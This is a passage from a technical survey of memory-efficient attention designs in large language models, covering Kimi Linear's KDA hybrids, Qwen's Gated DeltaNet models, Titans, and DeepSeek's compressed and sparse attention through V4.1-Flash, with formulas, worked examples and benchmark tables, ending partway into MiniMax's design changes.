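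With the usual 128-number keys, each head can store at most 128 associations exactly. It can store more if recall only has to be approximate, because keys that are nearly at right angles interfere little with each other. In a plain sum with n random keys of length d, the interference is about √(n/d) times as large as the value being recalled. With d = 128, that is half the value's size at 32 associations, equal to it at 128, and ten times as large at 12,800. A later layer can sometimes identify the value from a noisy copy, especially when there are few candidates. Full attention avoids this problem because it stores each value separately and its softmax can put nearly all the weight on one key even when others are similar. To do this, its memory has to grow with the context, as Haris and Onak's lower bound requires.

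### Copying and recall

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener, Kakade and Malach studied this weakness in *Repeat After Me* (2024). They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy far longer texts than a model with a fixed-size state can. They also found that trained transformers were much better than state space models at copying text and looking up numbers in a phone book.

The rules for updating the state have improved since then, and *Kimi Linear* compares three of them on small models with two layers and two heads each. The first task is to write a series of random tokens backwards. The second is to read pairs of letters and digits and then give the digits for several of the letters. The third is to keep track of 64 separate stacks, in which the last item added is the first to come out. Moonshot's own rule, a variant of Gated DeltaNet, had the highest accuracy as the texts grew from 256 to 2,048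 tokens. It also learned the first two tasks much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which uses decay without overwriting, failed all three tasks. The comparison covers only models with a fixed-size state, so it doesn't show how far they are from full attention.

*Titans* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, tests how well models recall a hidden fact when the surrounding text also takes up memory. In the easiest test, a passkey sits in repetitive filler. DeltaNet found it in 96.8% of cases at 2,000 tokens and 71.4% at 16,000. In a harder version, a number sits in ordinary prose, and DeltaNet's score fell from 47.2% to 5.4% over the same range. Varied prose keeps adding new associations to the memory, while repetitive filler keeps overwriting the same ones. Mamba-2 found the number in 98.4% of cases at 2,000 tokens and in none at 16,000, as expected if the model's decay had erased it.

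### Kimi Linear

A few attention layers can supply the exact recall that these models lack, because attention can look up the individual tokens of a name or number. The state layers carry the general content forward in a fixed amount of memory. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot AI released in October 2025, repeats a block of three state layers followed by one layer of full attention. It has 48 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

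Kimi Linear's state layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which replaces the single decay factor a with a separate one for each of the key's 128 numbers. In the timetable example, KDA could let the bus fade while keeping the train. The attention layers use multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that stores a short compressed vector in place of full keys and values.

To choose the ratio, Moonshot trained 16-layer models with the same amount of computation and measured their perplexity on text unlike the training data:

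| State layers per attention layer | Perplexity in training | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Going from one state layer to three improved perplexity by just 0.01, so the main reason to prefer three is to save memory. Details of the state layer mattered more, and perplexity rose from 5.65 to 5.81 when Moonshot replaced the layer's output gating function with the one from the original Gated DeltaNet. The models of this size in the report trained on 4,096-token texts, so the table is weak evidence of how many attention layers a model needs to find a detail in a million tokens.

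The main experiment is larger. Moonshot trained three models of 48 billion weights on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, one with full attention throughout, one with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers and one with KDA in their place. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with short prompts, they scored 47.2, 47.9 and 51.0. Results on long inputs, at 128,000 tokens, were more mixed:

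| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear | Kimi Linear with rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 78.8 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| Frames (multi-hop questions) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 | 51.8 |

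*Kimi Linear* reports in its tables that full attention beat the new model on LongBench v2 and Frames and tied with it on a set of mathematics problems. These results contradict the claim in the abstract that the model beats full attention by a sizeable margin on every task tested. LongBench v2 and Frames require reasoning over several parts of a text, where full attention would be expected to help most, though the gaps are under two points.

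Moonshot left positional encoding out of Kimi Linear's attention layers because the decay in the KDA layers already encodes how far back a token is. With rotary encoding restored, the average fell below that of full attention (last column of the table). So Kimi Linear's lead on long texts comes from combining KDA with attention that has no positional encoding, not from the fixed-size state alone.

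### Memory and speed at a million tokens

Only every fourth layer of Kimi Linear has a cache that grows, which reduces the cache by up to 75%. The same layout in Llama 3 70B would shrink its cache for a million tokens from 328 GB to 82 GB. The fixed-size states in the other layers would add about 0.1 GB, assuming one state for each of the 64 heads in a layer and 2 bytes per number. The remaining cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

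Prefill was about as fast as with full attention up to 16,000 tokens, 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Since a quarter of the layers still compare all pairs of tokens, the speedup can't be much more than fourfold, however long the text is.

The gain in decoding is bigger. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) quotes Moonshot's times per output token at a million tokens as 1.84 milliseconds for Kimi Linear and 11.48 for full attention, a factor of 6.2. Reading a quarter of the cache explains at most a factor of four. *Kimi Linear* attributes the result to larger batches, which are possible because each request uses less memory. Someone running one long session on their own machine would see less of this gain.

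### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes Kimi K3 in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* as a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 58 times as many as Kimi Linear. It keeps the KDA layers and the full-attention layers without positional encoding, in the same ratio of about three to one. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. According to SemiAnalysis, full attention appears in every fourth layer up to layer 92 and again in layer 93, so the model ends with two full-attention layers in a row.

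Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026. For this model, Moonshot kept all 69 KDA layers but switched the other 24 attention layers to sparse attention, in which an indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query.

Another Chinese company, Z.ai, used the same combination in August 2026. Raschka counts 34 KDA layers and 11 sparse attention layers in its GLM-5.3-Flash (*GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*). That a competitor adopted KDA is some evidence that it works outside Moonshot's own tests.

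### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Alibaba's Qwen team has used Gated DeltaNet hybrids from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post by LMSYS, which develops software for running models. The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, released in August 2026, previews the design of Qwen4 and has one sparse attention layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) tests whether the state layers are worth having. The Qwen team trained three 28-layer models on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer, with either Gated DeltaNet or a 128-token sliding window in the rest. Their average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9 for full attention, 51.2 for the sliding window and 53.8 for Gated DeltaNet.

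The sliding-window model beat full attention on average despite its tiny window, so part of the hybrids' advantage does not come from remembering distant text. Gated DeltaNet's average was another 2.7 points higher. Its biggest lead over the sliding-window model was on competition mathematics (54.0 to 45.5), but it scored lower on one of the two programming tests. Most of these tasks are short and the team reports one model of each kind, so the ranking is weak evidence about performance on long documents.

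The Qwen team disagrees with Moonshot about positional encoding. Qwen found that removing it from the attention layers made little difference during initial training, but after fine-tuning, the model failed to stop generating text much more often. Qwen therefore kept rotary encoding. The two companies measured different things, so both findings could be correct.

For the final model, the team first trained with full attention in every fourth layer and then switched those layers to sparse attention, using texts of 256,000 tokens. The new layers score earlier tokens in groups of four and read at most 512 groups, plus the last few tokens that don't yet fill a group. At a million tokens, one such layer runs 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. Here are both versions' scores on MRCR with eight similar items:

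| Context length | Full attention in every fourth layer | Sparse attention in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| 128K | 97.1 | 96.0 |
| 256K | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| 512K | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| 1M | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Both versions' scores collapse just beyond the length of the texts in that training stage. The most likely cause is a lack of training at such distances, not sparse selection, since the version without it did worse. The scores don't show whether the attention layers or the fixed-size states failed. The same models do much better on RULER, scoring 90.1 and 93.0 between 512,000 and a million tokens.

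### How far these hybrids have spread

Of the 59 releases in Tan and colleagues' inventory, 58 have a published design. Tan and colleagues label 26 of these as hybrids, but many of those only mix sliding windows with full attention. Fifteen have layers with a fixed-size state, and none uses only such layers.

| Release year | Models with a published design | With fixed-size-state layers |
|---|---|---|
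| 2022–2024 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 16 | 6 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 9 |

The share rose from nothing to over a third in 2025 and has stayed about the same since. Seven of the 15 models are Qwen's, and the others come from Nvidia, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and the MiniCPM project. MiniMax has since dropped its version, Lightning Attention. Ten of the 15 have about three state layers per attention layer.

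Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand and didn't weight them by use, so the proportions are only a rough guide. They also looked at 11 of the highest-scoring open models in September 2026. Five had fixed-size states, and all 11 kept some layers that can look up individual tokens.

### Titans: a memory that trains while it reads

In the gated delta rule, the small model inside each head is a single matrix. *Titans* replaces it with a small neural network M, whose weights change with every token even when the rest of the model is fixed. The network learns to return the value v for the key k, and its error is |M(k) − v|². The update has two parts:

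$$U_t=m_t\,U_{t-1}-b_t\,\nabla|M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t|^2$$

$$M_t=a_t\,M_{t-1}+U_t$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change to the weights that would increase the error fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. A large gradient means that the memory predicted the value badly, which Titans calls surprise. If the memory already returns (8, 2) for the train and the text repeats that time and platform, the gradient is zero and the token adds nothing new. If the text changes the time to 20 o'clock, the gradient is large. The gates a, b and m are again computed from the current token. With m set to zero and a single matrix as the network, the update matches the gated delta rule except for a factor of two and the point at which the decay is applied.

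The factor m adds momentum, so a surprising token keeps changing the memory for some time. The paper includes it because an important event may be surprising only at its start. But the momentum term repeats the earlier correction and doesn't give more weight to the tokens that follow, which may contain the details.

Surprise is also an imperfect sign of importance. A page of random serial numbers is surprising but rarely worth remembering, while the colour of a coat in a detective story may be unsurprising when it is mentioned and matter later. The trained gates can compensate for some of this. A network with several layers isn't limited to d exact associations, but the number of bits it can store is still limited.

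Google's researchers tested the memory alone and in three combinations with attention. The best of these, memory as context, reads the text in segments and gives the attention layers what the memory returns for each segment. The hardest of their hidden-fact tests asks for a word:

| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 42.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 46.2 | 20.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
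| TTT | 78.8 | 28.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans, memory alone | 90.4 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory as context | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.6 | 95.2 |

TTT, an earlier design that also trains a small model while reading, failed at 16,000 tokens too. So training during reading is not enough by itself, and the decay and momentum in Titans may explain the difference. But the table omits Gated DeltaNet, the closest relative of Titans with a decay gate, and 16,000 tokens is short by 2026 standards.

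The paper's most striking result is that Titans beat every other model tested, including GPT-4, on BABILong. This benchmark scatters the facts of a simple story through a long text and tests whether a model can link them. But the researchers fine-tuned Titans for the comparison and not GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that the small model has the better memory in general.

Google released no code with the Titans paper, which left some details unclear, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. They tested it on filling in masked words, forecasting time series and recommending products. It didn't always beat established methods, which they attribute to the way it cuts the input into chunks, but adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. None of these tasks requires finding a fact in a long text, so the recall scores above still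 rest on Google's own experiments.

Successors to Titans, from overlapping groups of researchers, have changed how the memory learns. *ATLAS* (2025) fits it to a window of recent tokens instead of only the latest one, and *It's All Connected* (2025) tries error measures that are less sensitive to extreme values. Tan and colleagues' inventory of 59 releases lists none with a Titans-type memory.

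## Compressing entries and selecting among them in DeepSeek-V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash

Even in hybrid models such as Kimi Linear, the attention layers have a cache that grows with the text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, has been shrinking this cache in its own models since 2024. The models still keep an entry for every stretch of the text, however old, but each generation stores less per token and reads a smaller share of what it stores. The first DeepSeek model used about 389,000 bytes of cache per token, and V4.1-Flash uses 890.

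### Multi-head latent attention

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having fewer keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, instead stores one short vector from which the model can compute the keys and values of all heads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the method in three formulas:

$$c=W_D\,h,\qquad k=W_K\,c,\qquad v=W_V\,c$$

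The vector h is the layer's input for one token. Multiplying it by W_D gives the latent vector c, and each head uses its own W_K and W_V to turn c into a key and a value. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the cache holds only c and a small extra key for the token's position. In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 numbers and the extra key has 64, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer. The model has 128 heads with keys and values of 128 numbers each, so an ordinary cache would hold 32,768, about 57 times as many.

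The program doesn't have to rebuild the key of every earlier token, because it can apply W_K to the query instead. Suppose c is (2, 1) and W_K produces the sum and difference of its two numbers, so the key is (3, 1). A query of (1, 2) then gets a score of 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Applying W_K to the query instead gives (3, −1), and its dot product with c is also 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. Position has its own small key because rotary position encoding would otherwise prevent this shortcut by inserting a rotation that changes with the distance between two tokens.

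The saving reduces flexibility, since the keys and values of all 128 heads have to be combinations of the same 512 numbers. Training determines what those numbers preserve, and the model can't later recover what they leave out. The V3 report describes the quality as comparable to that of ordinary attention. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) mentions the need for custom GPU code as a practical drawback. The method also leaves the number of comparisons unchanged.

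### V3.2 scores every token and reads 2,048

DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a selection step (DeepSeek, 2025). In each layer, an indexer scores every earlier token for the current query. The attention heads then read only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The other tokens stay in the cache, so the indexer can select a different set for the next query.

The score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

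$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The indexer has several heads of its own. Head j has a query q and a weight w, both computed from the current token. Each earlier token has a single key k that all indexer heads share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

This example uses the memo from the discussion of deletion, "Memo: train leaves nine sharp. When?", and an indexer with two heads; all numbers are invented. For the token "when", the two queries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights 1 and 0.5.

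| Earlier token | Indexer key | Head 1 after ReLU | Head 2 after ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | (−3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| train | (−1, 4) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| leaves | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| nine | (3, −2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| sharp | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If attention may read two tokens, it reads "nine" and "train". Without the ReLU, the mismatch in head 1 would lower the score of "train" to 1, and attention would read "leaves" instead. DeepSeek chose ReLU for its speed.

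All 128 attention heads in a layer attend to the same 2,048 selected tokens, whereas most eviction methods choose tokens separately for each head. A token that matters to only one head could be left out, but the large size of the selection reduces this risk. A token that gets half of one head's attention and none from the others has 0.4% of the layer's total. At most 255 other tokens can have a share that large, so an accurate indexer would always include it.

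The indexer takes about a tenth as much computation as the attention it serves, according to *IndexCache* (2026). But it compares each token with every earlier one in every layer, so the total computation still grows with the square of the text's length.

### Training the indexer

DeepSeek started from V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with full attention, and trained the indexer to imitate that attention. For each query, the training program adds up the attention weights of all heads and scales the totals to sum to one. This gives a target distribution p. The indexer's loss is

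$$L=\sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,\text{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

The KL divergence D is a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, and it is zero when they are equal.

DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, in a warm-up of 2.1 billion tokens, while the model kept using full attention. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. In this second stage, the main model learned only from next-token prediction and the indexer only from the imitation loss.

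This scheme has two weaknesses. First, the target leaves out the value vectors, though Wan and colleagues showed that a token with a tiny weight can be important because of its value vector. Second, the loss in the second stage covers only the tokens that the indexer has selected, so it doesn't correct the indexer when it fails to select an important token.

The limit of 2,048 tokens is also low compared with the nearly 10,000 tokens that held 90% of a head's attention in the six novels. But that figure comes from a Qwen model with full attention. V3.2 could have adjusted to the limit during its 944 billion tokens of training, for instance by concentrating its attention. DeepSeek doesn't report whether it did.

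The evidence that V3.2 works is nevertheless better than the evidence for its successors, because DeepSeek could compare it with V3.1-Terminus. Sparse attention was the only change to the architecture, and an experimental version released in September 2025 went through the same fine-tuning as V3.1-Terminus. The two models scored similarly on standard benchmarks and had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models' answers. In outside tests, the experimental version scored four points higher on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, and did better on several measures of Fiction.liveBench, which asks about long stories.

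This comparison is close to controlled, but the sparse model had trained on almost a trillion more tokens, and the extra training could hide a small loss from attending to fewer tokens. To rule this out, DeepSeek would have had to give V3.1 the same extra training with full attention. V3.2 also trained on at most 128,000 tokens at a time, so the comparison doesn't show how sparse attention performs on longer texts.

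### V4 merges tokens first

DeepSeek released its V4 models, which accept a million tokens, in April 2026. DeepSeek (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both alternate between two kinds of attention layer:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the text into one entry for every 4 tokens. An indexer then picks the best entries for each query, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.
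- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the results, with no indexer.

Merging is a weighted average in which the model computes the weights from the tokens themselves:

$$C=\sum_j s_j\odot c_j,\qquad s_j=\text{softmax}_j(z_j+b_j)$$

Here c_j is what token j would contribute to the entry, z_j is a vector of pooling scores for that token, and b_j is a learned adjustment for its place in the group. The sign ⊙ means that the program multiplies the two vectors number by number. Each of the 512 positions in the vector has its own softmax over the tokens, so different tokens can dominate different parts of the entry. Here is an invented example for the first two positions:

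| Token | First number | Pooling score | Weight | Second number | Pooling score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| nine | 10 | 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| sharp | 4 | 1 | 0.11 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Merged entry** | **8.6** | | | **3.9** | | |

The first number comes mostly from "nine" and the second mostly from "leaves". In the four-token layers, each entry draws on eight tokens, the four in its group and the four before it, which should help when a phrase spans two groups.

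This step loses information in a way that selection doesn't. The model sets the pooling weights when it writes the entry, before it sees a later question, and then discards the separate tokens. It can later retrieve the entry for "leaves at nine sharp" but can't recover the individual tokens from it. Text in which every token counts, such as a serial number, is probably the hardest case.

V4 saves more memory by using each entry as both key and value. Because the entry carries a position-dependent rotation, the attention output would carry it too, so the model rotates the output back. V4 also adds a learned number to the softmax's denominator, which acts as an attention sink.

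Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens in unmerged form. The developers of vLLM, the serving software, explain that the design requires this because a merged entry contains information from all tokens in its group, so a token in the middle of the group can't read the entry without getting information from later tokens. Without the unmerged tokens, the hundredth token of a text would have nothing to read in a layer that merges 128 tokens into each entry.

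### The counts at a million tokens

A million tokens produce 250,000 entries in a four-token layer and about 7,800 in a 128-token layer. For each new token, a layer then handles the following numbers of entries:

| Layer | Stored | Scored by the indexer | Read by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, merging 4 tokens | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1,024, plus 128 recent tokens |
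| V4-Pro, merging 128 tokens | about 7,800 | none | about 7,800, plus 128 recent tokens |

The 1,024 selected entries represent about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the text. The other kind of layer covers the whole text, but only as averages over 128 tokens, about a paragraph each.

DeepSeek states that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The table below uses the published sizes to check the 27%, counting two operations per active weight and two per multiplication in attention. This estimate leaves out differences in numerical precision and assumes that V3.2's indexers have 64 heads with 128 numbers each, like V4's.

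| Billions of operations per new token | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 74 | 98 |
| Indexers | 999 | 123 |
| Attention to selected entries | 35 | 9 |
| Attention to 128-token entries | – | 65 |
| **Total** | **1,108** | **295** |

The ratio is 27%. At this length, 90% of V3.2's computation would go to selecting which entries to read. Most of V4's saving comes from giving the indexer fewer entries to score and using it in only half of the layers. Even in V4-Pro, the indexers require over ten times as much arithmetic as the attention to the entries they select.

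vLLM's developers calculate that a million tokens take up 9.62 GiB of cache in V4-Pro and 83.9 GiB in a model built like V3.2, with 16-bit numbers in both. About 97% of V4-Pro's cache is in the 30 layers that merge 4 tokens, and almost none is in the 31 layers that merge 128. In practice V4 stores most numbers in 8 or 4 bits, which reduces V4-Pro's total to about 5 GB. Llama 3 70B would need 328 GB for the same number of tokens.

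### V4 on long texts

On MRCR, which tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart, V4-Pro's accuracy with eight such items stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but drops to 0.59 at a million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a post by Hugging Face, the company that hosts the model files. DeepSeek's own table gives V4-Pro 83.5 on "MRCR 1M", which evidently includes shorter texts, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order was the same on CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use, with 71.7 for Claude, 62.0 for V4-Pro and 53.8 for Gemini.

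A score of 0.59 is much higher than Qwen's experimental hybrid scored at the same length, but far below OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. The cause of the drop isn't clear. The merged entries may have lost the detail needed to tell eight poems apart, the indexer may pick the wrong entries, or the model may have had too little training on texts this long. DeepSeek could test the second explanation without retraining by letting the model read all 250,000 entries, which are still in memory, but it reports no such test.

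Reasoning before answering raised V4-Pro's overall MRCR score from 44.7 to 83.3 and its CorpusQA score from 35.6 to 56.5. Reasoning helps models with full attention too, but it may help a sparse model in an additional way. Each token the model writes triggers a new selection, so a later query can select an entry that an earlier one missed.

V4 has no counterpart to V3.1-Terminus. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash scored 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5 on LongBench v2, compared with 40.2 for V3.2, but the new models also differed in their training data, optimiser and connections between layers. DeepSeek acknowledges that keeping many components with only preliminary validation made the architecture relatively complex, and plans to find out which are essential.

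Outside researchers have tested how precise V4's indexer needs to be. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) keeps only the sign of each number in the indexer's stored keys in V4-Flash, which reduces each number from 8 bits to one. The model got 228 of 480 AIME 2025 attempts right, compared with 234 before, a difference well within chance. These competition problems are short, though, so the result is weak evidence about finding one passage in a million tokens. The same GPUs could hold 34% more tokens and produced 16% more output per second in a test with prompts of about 128,000 tokens.

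DeepSeek itself made a milder change of this kind by rounding the index scores from 32 to 16 bits, which doubled the speed of picking the top entries and kept 99.7% recall. Recall, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) defines it, is the share of the indexer's exact top choices that a faster method also finds. High recall therefore means that the faster method agrees with the indexer, but the indexer itself could still pick the wrong entries.

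### V4.1-Flash shares entries between layers

V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, gives up most of V4's merging and saves memory by having layers share their entries. It has 552 billion weights in its main network and 40 layers. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek (2026) describes three modes for an attention layer:

- In Full mode, a layer writes its own entries and makes its own selection.
- In Reindex mode, it uses the entries of an earlier layer but selects from them with its own query.
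- In Reuse mode, it takes over both the entries and the selection.

The first two layers read only the last 128 tokens. The next 18 form three groups of six, each with one Full layer followed by five Reuse layers, and they merge tokens in pairs. The last 20 form five groups of four and don't merge tokens. The first of these groups starts with a Full layer, the other four start with a Reindex layer, and the remaining layers are Reuse layers. So only the four Full layers, out of 40 layers in total, write long-term entries. Every layer still has its own queries and its own recent window, so layers that share the same 512 selected entries can weight them differently.

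These entries are also smaller than V4's because DeepSeek stores their numbers in 4 bits. Each number is rounded to one of 15 values, from −6 to 6, multiplied by a scale it shares with 15 neighbours. With a scale of 1, for example, 2.4 becomes 2 and 5.2 becomes 6. DeepSeek applied this rounding during fine-tuning so that the model could adapt, and describes the loss in quality as marginal. It kept the recent window in 8 bits because that part proved more sensitive to rounding.

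The figure of 890 bytes per token follows from the published sizes. An entry's 512 numbers take 256 bytes, their scales take 32, and its indexer key takes 68, for a total of 356 bytes. Each of the three Full layers that merge pairs writes half an entry per token, and the one that doesn't merge writes a whole entry, which makes 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token. A million tokens take up 0.89 GB, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs.

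The new design avoids much of V4's blurring because its last 20 layers can again select single tokens. But each of those layers reads only 512 older tokens out of a million, and no layer reads an averaged version of the whole text any more. This could hurt performance on tasks that depend on the whole text, such as finding the most common words in a long list. DeepSeek reports no results for such a task.

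### How much sharing a model tolerates

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports an outside test of one part of this idea on DeepSeek-V3.2. Only a fraction of the layers make their own selections, and the others reuse those selections. The table shows the change in score from the original V3.2, with an asterisk where the uncertainty interval excludes zero.

| Layers with their own selection | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
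|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| 1 in 8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6* |
| 1 in 32 | −2.7* | −8.6* | −29.8* |

Distillation, a form of extra training by imitation, reduced the loss from 29.8 points to 5.2. In V4.1-Flash, 8 of the 38 layers with long-range attention make their own selection, or about 1 in 5, which is within the range where the test found no clear harm. One result doesn't fit the pattern, since the RULER score fell by 2.7 points when every second layer selected for itself. The interval for that result also excludes zero, so small differences in this table mean little. The test covers only shared selections. Each layer in V3.2 kept its own entries, so the bolder step of sharing entries has no comparable outside test.

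V4.1-Flash also limits its four Reindex layers to searching a pool of candidate tokens. For each query, the first Full layer in the second half scores all earlier tokens and puts up to 16,384 of them in the pool. If that layer ranks a token too low, none of the later layers can read it for that query, but the next query gets a new pool.

As a result, computation per generated token rises by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, according to DeepSeek. The rise comes from the four Full layers, which still scan the whole text. At a million tokens, they score a total of 2.5 million entries for each new token, and the computation would keep growing with longer texts.

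### Half of the layers skip the prompt

DeepSeek calls the first half of the 40 layers an encoder and the second half a decoder. The model computes all of the decoder's long-term entries from the output of layer 20, the last encoder layer, so during prefill it runs the prompt through the encoder only. This nearly halves the computation needed to process a prompt. The model uses 8 billion weights per token during prefill and 16 billion during generation, which suits agents because they read long tool outputs and write comparatively little.

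The drawback is that older text gets less processing. In an ordinary model, layer 35 can use what layer 34 computed about a token on page one. In V4.1-Flash, every decoder layer uses the encoder's output for that token. If following a chain of links through a document takes more than 20 layers, the model has to do the rest while it writes its answer. DeepSeek describes the performance as comparable to that of its baseline but gives no figures.

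The recent window complicates this shortcut, since each decoder layer computes its window from its own input. Rebuilding the windows of 20 layers exactly would require running 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens through the decoder, because each layer's window depends on another 128 tokens in the layer below. DeepSeek runs only the last 128, so the first of these has no earlier tokens to attend to, and the rebuilt values are slightly wrong.

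The same method also saves disk space. When a user returns to an old session, V4.1-Flash loads the long-term entries from disk and rebuilds the encoder's window from the last 128 tokens of the saved text. In V4, saved windows took up almost half of the disk cache. Dropping them and shrinking the long-term entries reduces disk use to about an eighth of V4-Flash's. However, the entries for new text then depend slightly on where the session resumed, so the same conversation can produce different entries. DeepSeek calls the effect on answers negligible but again gives no scores.

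### What DeepSeek tested

DeepSeek reports only one dedicated long-context score for V4.1-Flash. On LongBench v2, before fine-tuning, the model scored 45.2, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash and 51.5 for V4-Pro. It has almost twice as many weights as V4-Flash and was trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so a gain of half a point is small. This could mean that the smaller cache reduces accuracy somewhat on long documents, or that scores on this test depend on the number of active weights. DeepSeek gives no MRCR or CorpusQA results for V4.1-Flash, although it used both to evaluate V4.

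The model improved a great deal as an agent. It solved 74.2% of the software tasks in DeepSWE, up from 54.4% for V4-Flash and about level with Claude Opus 5. Such sessions can get long, and a model that kept losing track of its earlier work would be unlikely to reach that score. But most of the gain could come from better training, and an agent can reread a file it has forgotten, unlike a model answering questions about a fixed text.

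V4.1-Flash used sparse attention from the start of its training, so there is no earlier full-attention version to compare it with. DeepSeek warns that selection errors and the approximate windows may still reduce the model's abilities in untested situations, and names sparse retrieval over long contexts as a priority for further tests.

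## Three attention designs at one company: MiniMax M1, M2 and M3

DeepSeek kept refining sparse attention from one model to the next. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also publishes its models' weights, has by contrast changed its attention design twice since January 2025. Text-01 and M1 combined linear attention with full attention, M2 used full attention in every layer, and M3 uses sparse attention in nearly every layer. MiniMax has published an unusually frank account of the first change and some of the test results behind both changes.

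### Lightning Attention in Text-01 and M1

Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention, so it folds each token into a fixed-size state. Its update is the running sum with a decay factor:

$$S_t=\lambda\,S_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{T}$$

The factor λ is a constant that differs between heads but doesn't depend on the text. Unlike Gated DeltaNet, Lightning Attention doesn't erase an old value before it writes a new one. In the timetable example, the state returns (9, 2) for a train that leaves at 9 from platform 2. If the departure moves to 8 and λ is 0.9, Lightning Attention returns 0.9 × (9, 2) + (8, 2) = (16.1, 3.8), and 16.1 is close to neither departure time. The name "Lightning Attention" refers to the program that runs this method on a GPU.

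Text-01 had seven Lightning Attention layers for every layer of full attention, and M1, a reasoning model released in June 2025, kept that layout. Only one layer in eight has a cache that grows with the text, so the design could save a lot of memory.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax (2025) explained the change in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* While the company was developing Text-01, its hybrids did as well as full attention on the tests common at the time, which covered knowledge, mathematics, reasoning puzzles and long documents. At a larger scale, the hybrids were clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on linking several facts.

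A small weakness in looking up single facts could produce this pattern, although MiniMax doesn't offer this explanation. Suppose full attention finds the right fact 99.5% of the time and a hybrid 98% of the time. A test with one lookup per question shows a gap of 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. If a question needs ten lookups and all must succeed, the success rates fall to 95% and 82%.

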